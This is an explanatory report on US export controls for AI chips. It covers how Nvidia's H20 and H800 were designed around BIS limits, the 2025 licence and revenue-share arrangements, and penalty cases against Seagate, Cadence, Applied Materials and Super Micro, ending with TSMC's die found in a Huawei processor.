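The H20 runs at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 150 trillion, a chip of its size would have had a TPP of exactly 2,400 and fallen into the lower tier. The H20's large area also kept it out of that tier, because the same computing power on 740 square millimetres of silicon would have had a density of 3.2, enough to qualify.

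Nvidia had to cut far more from the H20 than from the A800. At this arithmetic, the H20 is only about 15% as fast as the H100. But BIS had dropped the 2022 rule's limit on transfer rate, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the A800's rate.

### Why the H20 was still useful

The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read from its own memory. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The H20 also has more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with the H100's 80.

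Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, which means running a model after training. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. It does little arithmetic with each number, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed.

Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and one user is waiting for an answer. At 4,000 gigabytes per second, the H20 can read the weights about 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second. The H100's limit is about 48. The H20's limit is 19% higher even though it has a fraction of the H100's computing power, which is close to the advantage of just over 20% that Patel and colleagues gave for language model inference.

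In training, a chip applies each weight to many tokens at once, so it does much more arithmetic for each number it reads, and the H100 is much faster. For the same reason, the H100 is also better at reading a long prompt and at serving many users at once. The claim that the H20 was "faster than the H100" is therefore true of one important kind of work but not of most others.

In 2023 it was reasonable to treat inference as less sensitive than training. That changed in late 2024 with reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Developers also came to rely on inference during training, to generate practice data and to let a model try a problem many times and learn from the attempts that worked. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in April 2025 that chips like the H20 had become critical to building the best models, and that BIS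 should either add memory bandwidth to its limits or restrict data centre chips packaged with the fastest memory. BIS had already restricted exports of that memory when sold separately, but a Chinese company could still buy it attached to an H20.

### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and the new chip enabled China to do AI, she was "going to control it the very next day". She acknowledged that some chief executives in the audience were "a little cranky" about lost revenue. Nvidia replied that it was following "the government's clear guidelines", according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*.

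Little more than a week later, Raimondo told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will, and should sell AI chips to China", since most would go to commercial uses, but not the most powerful chips, which would let China train its most advanced models. She had spoken to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who promised to follow the rules, and the department was now working with companies on where the limits lay, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China*.

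The two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because in both Raimondo objected to chips that would help China train leading models. But in the first she objected to designing chips to the limit at all, while in the second she accepted the practice if the chip was weak enough at training. The H20 was acceptable by the second standard, and the government did not restrict it for another 16 months.

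### What DeepSeek did with the chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided the best-known test of the redesigned chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. V3 and the reasoning model R1, which followed in January 2025, came close enough to the best American models to alarm policymakers in Washington, some of whom spoke of a "Sputnik moment".

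Nvidia sold H800s freely for nearly seven months in 2023, and according to DeepSeek, the chips sold in that time were enough to train V3. This supports BIS's finding that the H800's slower links made little difference to training. It also shows how long the effects of a gap in the rules can last, because H800s were still being used to train models more than a year after BIS banned further sales.

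Much less is known about DeepSeek's use of the H20. The Institute for Progress wrote that DeepSeek trained its models largely on Nvidia chips, the vast majority of them H800s and H20s, but its source was an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and DeepSeek has not published an inventory. There is better evidence that other Chinese companies wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in February 2025 that orders for the chip had jumped as Chinese companies adopted the models.

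Critics and supporters of export controls both cited DeepSeek as proof. Critics said the company had shown that restrictions do not stop a capable developer. Supporters pointed out that it had used American chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so they saw its success as evidence of gaps in the controls. They could also quote DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The supporters have the stronger argument about V3 because DeepSeek used H800s to build it, although one model cannot show how the company would have done without them.

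### The April 2025 licence requirement

By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress urged BIS to stop the shipments with an is-informed letter and argued that the shipments probably broke an existing rule.

Under that rule, which concerns end use, even a chip outside both tiers needs a licence if the seller knows it will go into a "supercomputer" in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. By the think tank's figure, each H20 can perform 74 trillion, so about 2,700 of them would make a supercomputer. A cluster of that size would take up only about 15,000 cubic feet, including the aisles between its racks. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had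 to divide their order among nearly 500 separate clusters, although the usual practice is to build clusters as large as possible.

The figure of 74 trillion is open to challenge because it comes from a format called TF32, in which the chip saves time by multiplying at reduced precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches 44 trillion, and a supercomputer would need about 4,500 chips. But the buyers would still have to build almost 300 clusters, so the objection does not justify the order. The think tank's evidence that Tencent had already built such a machine is weaker. It depends partly on published instructions for adjusting a finished model on H20s, which do not show what Tencent used for the main training run.

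If the argument is right, the H20 sales were not clearly within the letter of the rules. Nvidia designed the chip to avoid the limits on items, but the limits on use still applied. Whether Nvidia broke the limits on use would depend on what it knew about its customers' plans, and an order this large is at least a red flag.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its transfer rate or a combination of the two. This dealt with the gap in the 2023 rule for Nvidia alone, without amending the rule. NPR reported the same day that the administration had backed away from restricting the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April. It told investors that the government wanted to address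 the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

By then Nvidia had made or ordered a great many H20s that it could not easily sell elsewhere, because customers in other countries could buy better chips. It first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, then wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended on 27 April. That is about 32 times the $140 million that an exporter of chip-design software agreed to pay that July to settle actual violations. The write-off was not a penalty, and Nvidia could afford it, but it was far larger than any fine on a chip company under export law. BIS did not have to prove a violation to cause it.

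### The 15% arrangement

In August 2025 the Trump administration reversed itself and agreed to license sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump described the H20 as "obsolete". An administration official told The Wire China that the deal looked worse than it was, because the chip now needed a licence, which it had not under President Biden. Former Biden officials replied that they would eventually have banned it.

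Lawyers and members of Congress questioned whether the government could take the money. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with an application for an export licence. The administration could call the payment a condition of the licence, since BIS may attach conditions, but a condition that requires payment is very hard to tell from a fee.

The arrangement also faces a constitutional objection. Article I prohibits any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters under this clause, because the amount depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue also depends on value. The government can answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that its chips come from Taiwan, so an H20 that goes straight to China has arguably never been exported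 from any American state. The second answer works only against the constitutional claim, because the ban on fees applies to licence applications wherever the goods are.

These objections may never reach a judge. Anyone who sues in federal court must show an injury, and the companies that would have paid also gained from the licences. The arrangement could therefore continue for a long time even if it were unlawful.

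The government ended up with little to collect. The administration had not put the payment into a regulation by late August, when Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia could ship some H20s under its existing licences without paying. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The administration moved on to licensing a stronger chip, the H200.

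The arrangement did more lasting damage to the government's explanation of why the controls exist. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, noted that American officials had always denied China's charge that the controls were a form of economic leverage. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI plan, went further and called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves"; he thinks the real aim is economic competition. It is harder to blame a company for defeating the purpose of a rule when the government will waive the rule for a share of the proceeds.

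### Is it wrong to design to the limit?

Nvidia's defence rests on the purpose of a published limit. BIS uses numbers so that exporters can work out for themselves whether a chip needs a licence. In 2023 it revised its measure of computing power because companies had complained that they could calculate the old one in several ways. BIS also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with trade. On this view, BIS chose to allow sales below the limit, and allowing them is part of the rule's purpose. If a company had to stay some unstated distance below the limit, it would be obeying an unwritten rule and would lose customers to a competitor that guessed a smaller distance.

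The case against Nvidia begins with the reasons BIS published alongside its limits. Nvidia knew from them that the government wanted to keep China from developing advanced AI for military use. It also knew far more than BIS about what each specification contributed to a chip's usefulness, so it could give up the one its customers would miss least. Nvidia reduced the transfer rate in 2022, then in 2023 cut arithmetic speed heavily while keeping the memory fast. BIS took about a year to respond the first time and longer the second, and in 2024 alone Nvidia made at least a million H20s. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024.

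The argument is strongest for the A800 and H800. They kept the full computing power of chips the government had just restricted, and they were nearly as good for the use that worried it most. The argument is weaker for the H20, because Nvidia removed about 85% of the computing power and the chip was poor at training, which Raimondo had said in December 2023 the United States could not allow. But by early 2025 Nvidia must have understood how important inference had become, and it kept selling the chip. The government presumably understood this too, and kept permitting the sales.

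Nvidia might have had more influence if it had engaged with the government earlier. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that the company had "wanted no line to be drawn" and could have done better by discussing where the line should go. Consulting the government beforehand would also help the regulator, which would learn about a redesigned chip before customers ordered it. But a regulator that has seen a chip and raised no objection cannot easily complain later that the chip defeats the rule's purpose.

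Better limits on each chip would not solve the problem, because they would not restrict the number of chips sold. In August 2025 Trump said he might allow a version of Nvidia's newer B300 with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Even with half its performance, the B300 would outperform the H100, according to Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said that Chinese companies could buy enough of the weakened chips to make up the difference, and that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

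## Fines, prosecutions and ordered audits: Seagate, Cadence, Applied Materials and Super Micro

Nvidia paid no fine over the A800, H800 or H20, because the government never accused it of breaking a rule by selling them. Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials paid settlements between 2023 and 2026 over sales to Chinese customers on the Entity List. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates, but not the company. Only the Super Micro case concerns AI chips. Seagate sold hard drives, Cadence sold chip-design tools and Applied Materials sold factory equipment, but the same regulations applied to them, and Seagate and Applied Materials had decided that the letter of the rules allowed their sales.

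### Seagate and the foreign direct product rule

Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate sold about 7.4 million hard drives, worth $1.1 billion, to Huawei or in deals involving Huawei. Seagate had no licence for these sales. The drives were foreign-made, so BIS could claim authority over them only through the foreign direct product rule.

The version of the rule that BIS wrote for Huawei took effect on 17 August 2020. As BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC* sets out, a sale needed a licence if it met two conditions. The seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal, and the item came from a foreign plant that was itself, in whole or in some major component, the direct product of certain American technology or software. The connection between American know-how and a hard drive can be quite long:

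1. An American company develops technology of a type that BIS has specified.
2. An equipment maker uses the technology to build a machine, such as a laser system that inspects disks for tiny defects.
3. A drive maker installs the machine in a factory outside the United States.
4. The factory makes a drive. Even if the drive contains no American parts, it now needs a licence to go to Huawei.

Seagate considered only the last stage of its manufacturing, which would exclude a machine that etches recording heads in Northern Ireland, well before the drive is complete. BIS cited a passage it had published with the rule in August 2020, stating that listed equipment "involved in any of the production stages is considered essential". Essential equipment counts as a major component of a plant, so one such machine at any stage was enough. BIS identified several, including the laser inspection system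 and the machines that etched and coated parts of the recording heads.

BIS had the stronger argument. If only the last stage counted, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by doing its final assembly on equipment with no American technology in it. Seagate also had plenty of warning that others read the rule differently. Its only two competitors in hard drives publicly stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate kept shipping even after one of its equipment suppliers notified it in January 2021 that the supplier's machines could trigger the licence requirement.

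Seagate's interpretation was also very profitable, which gave the company a strong reason not to ask BIS whether it was correct. After its competitors stopped selling to Huawei, Seagate was Huawei's only supplier of hard drives, and its sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. It diverted supply from an American customer to China and approved more than $1 billion in temporary credit for Huawei during 2021.

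In October 2022 Seagate maintained that its drives were not subject to the EAR and that it had complied with the law, Export Compliance Daily reported. Six months later it admitted the conduct in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether Seagate or the government had read the rule correctly. Seagate's belief that it was complying would not have been a defence, because the rule required only knowledge about the customer, and Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei.

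Seagate's penalty was $300 million, about 27% of the value of the sales. The legal maximum was twice the value of the sales, or about $2.2 billion. BIS (2023) called the fine the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history and said it was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on the shipments. Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary owe the money jointly, in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million until July 2028. BIS brought the case against the two companies and named no individual.

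The Seagate case matters beyond hard drives because BIS has expanded the foreign direct product rule in recent years to address concerns about China and Russia, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. A chip company whose products are made in Taiwan also has to look at the whole production line.

### Cadence and a customer with two names

Cadence exports software that engineers use to design chips and test the designs before manufacture. Its $140 million resolution in July 2025 depended on what it had reason to know. From 2002, its customers included the Central South CAD Center (CSCC) in Changsha, an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which China's Central Military Commission supervises. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in the TianHe supercomputers, which US officials believed supported nuclear weapons work.

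BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth $45.3 million. Screening the customer's name would not have caught them, because BIS did not add the alias to its list until June 2022. But people all over the company had seen signs of who CSCC was:

- Sales staff arranged training invitations for people "from CSCC" and addressed the letters to them at the university.
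- Engineers supervised an installation on the university's campus, and one technician described a customer site as a "military based campus".
- A regional vice president told colleagues that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer.
- A credit manager could find "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague who searched in Chinese did no better.

Even the address on file did not exist. It differed by one word from an address on the campus.

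Some employees in China hid the real customer from compliance staff, and the head of sales there told colleagues in May 2015 to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Cadence had a single export control officer at the time, and some employees earned commissions for meeting sales quotas, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence's $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*. In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that the deals involved no forbidden user or use, and it kept selling to CSCC for another 20 months.

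Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military users led them to check customers more thoroughly, and they froze CSCC's account. The company then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. One employee called Phytium "the same customer". Under the EAR, nobody may transfer an item knowing that an earlier export of it was illegal, so moving CSCC's software and designs to Phytium was a new violation. BIS also charged Cadence with attempting to move the hardware. The last three of the 61 violations concerned software downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron after BIS had listed those companies, though Cadence withheld the keys needed to use most of that software.

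BIS imposed $95.3 million in penalties on Cadence and the Justice Department nearly $118 million, but each agency gave credit for part of what Cadence paid the other. The net total was just over $140 million, about 3.1 times the value of the sales to CSCC. The Justice Department's penalty includes a forfeiture of $45 million, roughly the value of the sales (BIS, 2025). The remaining $72.5 million or so is the criminal fine, which the Justice Department set 20% below the maximum. These figures are consistent with a maximum of about $90.6 million, twice the value of the sales.

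Cadence got only partial credit for cooperating because it did not volunteer relevant messages or interviews with certain employees in China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported a law firm's conclusion that American authorities expect cooperation even when it conflicts with Chinese law. This puts any company with a Chinese subsidiary in a difficult position and gives it another reason to find problems before investigators do.

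The company pleaded guilty and paid. Prosecutors announced no charges against any of the employees, many of whom BIS describes as having since left.

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials makes equipment for chip factories, including ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Between 2016 and 2020 it sold 180 tools for about $1.4 billion to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials an is-informed letter requiring a licence for sales of certain equipment to SMIC, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

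The company had been preparing for something like this since the spring. Until then, it had built the main parts of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to China. Under the "dual-build" process, workers in Gloucester would start building a machine ordered by SMIC, then send it unfinished, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish the machine, test it and ship it to SMIC. The day after the letter arrived, a manager wrote that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea.

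BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes 54 illegal shipments to SMIC through Korea between March 2021 and June 2022, and two attempted ones. The equipment was worth $126.3 million. Applied Materials had also sought licences to ship directly to SMIC. It set up the Korean route at the same time because it feared that BIS would take too long or refuse, and that SMIC would switch to foreign suppliers. It estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year.

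The company's trade lawyers and compliance staff thought they had a legal basis. An item made abroad is generally outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, unless another rule, such as the foreign direct product rule, covers it. The company reasoned that its Korean subsidiary had "substantially transformed" the American parts and so produced a foreign-made machine. It wrote a checklist that gave heavy weight to hours of labour. Its software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block if a machine passed the checklist.

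BIS rejected the premise of this argument. Substantial transformation is a customs-law test that helps decide a product's country of origin for import purposes, and it does not appear in the EAR. The 25% threshold applies only to foreign-made items, and BIS considered these American because work on them had begun in Massachusetts for a particular Chinese customer and almost all the parts had come from there. Labour in Korea was irrelevant, since the EAR do not count labour when measuring American content. One type of module was only stored in Korea before going on to China.

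The law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks the case raises significant questions about how to treat goods assembled abroad with American components. BIS wrote that assembly abroad does not make an item foreign when it adds "little or no" foreign content, but did not say how much would be enough. A company that finished a half-built American machine with a substantial share of Korean parts would still have to guess whether the machine counted as foreign. The gap is now smaller for SMIC, at least, because BIS has since widened the foreign direct product rule to cover such equipment, as Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) explains.

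Applied Materials had to pay $252,500,300 within 30 days, exactly twice the value of the equipment and, according to BIS (2026), the most the law allowed. BIS also said the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company. Prosecutors had used grand jury subpoenas to gather evidence but brought no criminal charges, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). TrendForce reported that the company told Reuters the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had both closed their investigations without action.

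BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules, but did not reduce its fine for that reason. Seagate had also misread the rules, and paid about a seventh of the maximum fine it faced. BIS did not explain in either order why it treated the two companies differently. Applied Materials had received a letter naming its customer, which may have made its mistake look worse, and a different administration was in office when it was fined.

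### The Super Micro prosecutions

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. That company appeared in the paperwork as the end user but allegedly sent many of the servers on to customers in China.

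The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, though they do not say that all the servers went there. They also accuse the defendants of deceiving Super Micro's own auditors and government inspectors about where the servers were. The three defendants were each charged with conspiring to violate export law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each.

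On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

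On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring with other businessmen to divert Nvidia servers while working for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American agencies are investigating (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The executive owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). If prosecutors can prove this, the case involves the military purpose of the chip controls much more directly than most smuggling cases do.

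On the day of the arrests, Super Micro said it was not a defendant (Supermicro, 2026, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*). Liaw left the board, and the company ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two. In October it repeated that the case had not affected its operations. Super Micro had faced an earlier export case involving Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

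Super Micro's shares fell about 12% in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests, according to Fortune (2026). The next day's fall wiped out more than $6 billion of market value, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). That loss was about 20 times the Seagate penalty, although nobody had accused the company itself of anything. Shareholders were presumably pricing in lost business and the risk of later charges as well as the arrests.

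Liaw was one of Super Micro's most senior people, so prosecutors could try to attribute Liaw's knowledge to the company. Super Micro can reply that the defendants deceived its compliance department, as prosecutors themselves say. But Cadence pleaded guilty even though employees had hidden the real customer from its compliance staff. BIS could also seek a civil penalty, up to a maximum of just over $1 billion if it could establish that Super Micro was responsible for illegal exports worth $510 million.

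### What determines the size of a penalty

| Case | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Individuals charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | None |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | Just over $140 million, net | 3.1 | None announced |
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | None |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, of which at least $510 million allegedly diverted | None so far | – | Three in March 2026, a fourth in December |

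Relative to sales, Cadence paid more than eleven times as much as Seagate, mainly because it faced a criminal case as well as a civil one. Cadence employees knew who the customer was and some hid it, while Seagate and Applied Materials sold fairly openly under a mistaken reading of the rules. What employees knew therefore has a large effect on the total penalty.

Penalties also depend on whether the company reported itself. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, voluntary disclosure of a serious violation cuts the starting point for the fine to no more than half the legal maximum. For Applied Materials, that would have been about $126 million. Under a similar Justice Department policy, a company that discloses a crime, cooperates fully and fixes the cause can usually expect to avoid prosecution. Cadence did not report itself to the department, which cited this as one reason for the plea terms.

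In April 2023, the day before it announced the Seagate settlement, BIS said it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. The law firm Paul Weiss called the changes to the disclosure programme controversial, understandably, since disclosure is hardly voluntary if a company pays more for keeping quiet. But companies often discover their own violations years before the government does, and without some pressure many would correct the problem and say nothing.

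These incentives have much less effect on companies in the position of Seagate or Applied Materials. A company that believes its sales are legal sees nothing to disclose unless it first doubts its own reading of the rules, and its lawyers may be under heavy commercial pressure not to question that reading.

### Who carries out the audits

All three settlements require audits of the company's export compliance, and the companies do most of the auditing themselves. Seagate had to hire an outside consultant with expertise in export law for its first audit, due in May 2024. Its own staff can carry out the other two, due in May 2026 and July 2027. Cadence and Applied Materials only have to do two internal audits each. Cadence's audits must examine how well the company oversees its Chinese subsidiary, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. Applied Materials' audits cover equipment exports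 to and within China in 2026 and 2027, and the company must also give BIS annual certifications.

The audits must follow BIS's standard audit questionnaire in substance, the reports go to a BIS field office, and a company that finds an actual or potential violation must promptly hand over the documents. But company employees decide which files to pull and whom to interview. The audits also come late, with Applied Materials' first report due about five years after its last illegal shipment.

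An audit of this kind is good at finding the mistakes that Seagate and Applied Materials made. Anyone who compares the company's written method for classifying goods with the text of the EAR should notice if the method omits a required test. An audit would also help with Cadence's downloads, since the company can check its download records against the Entity List. It is much weaker against employees who deliberately hide a customer. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, insiders deceived even the company auditors who went to look for the servers. An auditor who works only from the sales file would be even less likely to discover the deception.

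BIS enforces the audit requirement with the threat of a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction involving goods subject to the EAR and bars others from exporting such goods to it. Such an order could ruin a company that depends on American technology and sells worldwide. BIS imposed a five-year order on Seagate and a three-year order on Applied Materials, then suspended both. It will eventually waive the orders if the companies pay their fines and submit their audits on time.

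BIS can activate the ban if a payment or an audit is late, but neither settlement makes a new export violation a trigger in itself. An audit that uncovers new violations therefore does not automatically activate the ban. This gives the company a reason to report what it finds, although BIS could still open a new case. BIS may also find it hard to ban a large company, because a ban on Seagate or Applied Materials would hurt American customers and suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

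### Higher fines, less advice

Penalties are rising while the government does less to train companies and explain the rules to them, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, a September 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS concludes that companies need effective compliance programmes of their own more than ever. The combination is particularly unfortunate for cases like Seagate and Applied Materials. A clear answer from BIS might stop a company that has misread the foreign direct product rule, though not one that has hidden a customer.

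In a joint statement in November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) claimed an eighteen-fold increase in penalties over the Biden administration, but did not explain what they had measured. The figure probably doesn't refer to total penalties, because Seagate's $300 million penalty dates from the Biden years, and 18 times that alone would be $5.4 billion. BIS's penalties against Cadence and Applied Materials come to about $348 million together. The departments also counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump, which shows that prosecutors are now pursuing people as well as companies, at least in smuggling cases.

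CSIS notes that Congress is considering bills that could raise fines further. Whether a higher maximum would deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company makes a 20% profit on an illegal sale, a fine of twice the sale's value is ten times that profit. A company that cared only about money would still profit on average if its chance of paying the fine were below 10%. Doubling the maximum to four times the value would lower that threshold to 5%. Seagate's fine was only a little more than twice its estimated profit, so the threshold for its sales would have been just under 50%.

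Rewards for whistleblowers could make export violations more likely to be reported. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. At Cadence, sales staff, technicians and credit managers each knew part of the truth for years, and some of them were earning commissions on the sales. A large reward would have given at least one of them a strong financial reason to come forward.

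Rewards for informants would probably have made less difference at Seagate, because the company announced publicly that it expected to keep selling to Huawei. BIS needed to reach a decision sooner, since Seagate kept selling to Huawei for more than a year after the announcement.

### Sales that break no rule

Investigations are slow even when the facts favour the government. BIS settled with Seagate about 19 months after the last illegal sale, with Applied Materials after about three and a half years, and with Cadence almost ten years after its first illegal sale. Customers kept the goods in the meantime. A penalty can take away a seller's profit and deter its competitors, but it does not remove an ion implanter from a Chinese factory. Many of the tools that SMIC legally bought from Applied Materials before the restrictions are also still running.

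Every penalty also depended on a particular rule that already covered the sale. The version of the foreign direct product rule that Seagate broke took effect on 17 August 2020, so shipping the same drives to Huawei earlier would not have broken it. Applied Materials might have stayed within the law at the time if it had really built the machines in Korea, mostly from foreign parts, although SMIC would have ended up with much the same equipment. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, even though Cadence's staff thought of it and a listed university as the same customer. BIS could charge Cadence over the transfer to Phytium because the goods had already reached the university illegally.

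BIS has some room to consider purpose when it decides what the wording of a rule covers. In the Applied Materials case, it pointed out that the company had created the Korean process to keep selling to one listed customer, and had sent the American parts to Korea only for that customer's machines. These facts helped BIS argue that the machines had remained American. But BIS still had to find a breach of the rule on American goods, because a plan to get round a restriction is not in itself a violation if the goods and the buyer fall outside every rule.

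The settlements leave unclear how much room BIS has to interpret its rules. Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials all admitted the conduct, and none asked a judge to decide whether BIS had read the rules correctly. BIS may apply the same approach to manufacturers further from the final sale, and it could still penalise the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC over chips that reached Huawei. It could not have used any of these penalties against Nvidia for designing a chip just below a published limit, or against a seller whose Singapore customer lawfully rented servers to a developer in Beijing. Raising the maximum fine, however far, would make no difference in such cases because the seller would owe nothing.

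## TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei: a manufacturer that did not know its final customer

Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei but misread the rule that forbade the sales. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 it learned that silicon from its factories was inside one of Huawei's AI processors.

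### How a foundry loses sight of the user

A contract chipmaker, or foundry, makes chips that other companies design. The designer sends a file describing the circuit's layout, and the foundry prints many copies of that layout on a disc of silicon. Each copy becomes a die, a bare piece of silicon that is not yet a usable product. A packager then mounts one or more dies in a finished unit, often next to memory. Some foundries do their own packaging, but the designer may hire another company for it. The foundry's customer is the designer, and the foundry may never deal with the people who run the chips.

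The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives several reasons why a foundry may not know how powerful its chips are. Contracts can forbid the foundry to analyse confidential material such as the design file, and even with the file, it is hard to work out a chip's performance. If another company does the packaging, a designer can also order a die that stays below a limit and have the packager build it into a product that exceeds the limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that a foundry in this position cannot easily tell which export category a chip belongs to. It may therefore not know whether it needs a licence.

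### The die in the Ascend 910B

TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and how, found the TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI processor at the time. Earlier reports had credited the Chinese foundry SMIC with making the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, so the finding also suggested that Chinese factories were less advanced than some had thought.

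TSMC heard about the discovery before it became public. It notified the American and Taiwanese authorities around mid-October and stopped shipping to one customer. Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Reuters report, identified that customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered dies matching the one in the Huawei processor. Reuters could not establish how the die got from Sophgo's order into Huawei's product.

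Sophgo said it had obeyed the law and had never done business with Huawei. It also said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. TSMC declined to comment on the suspension.

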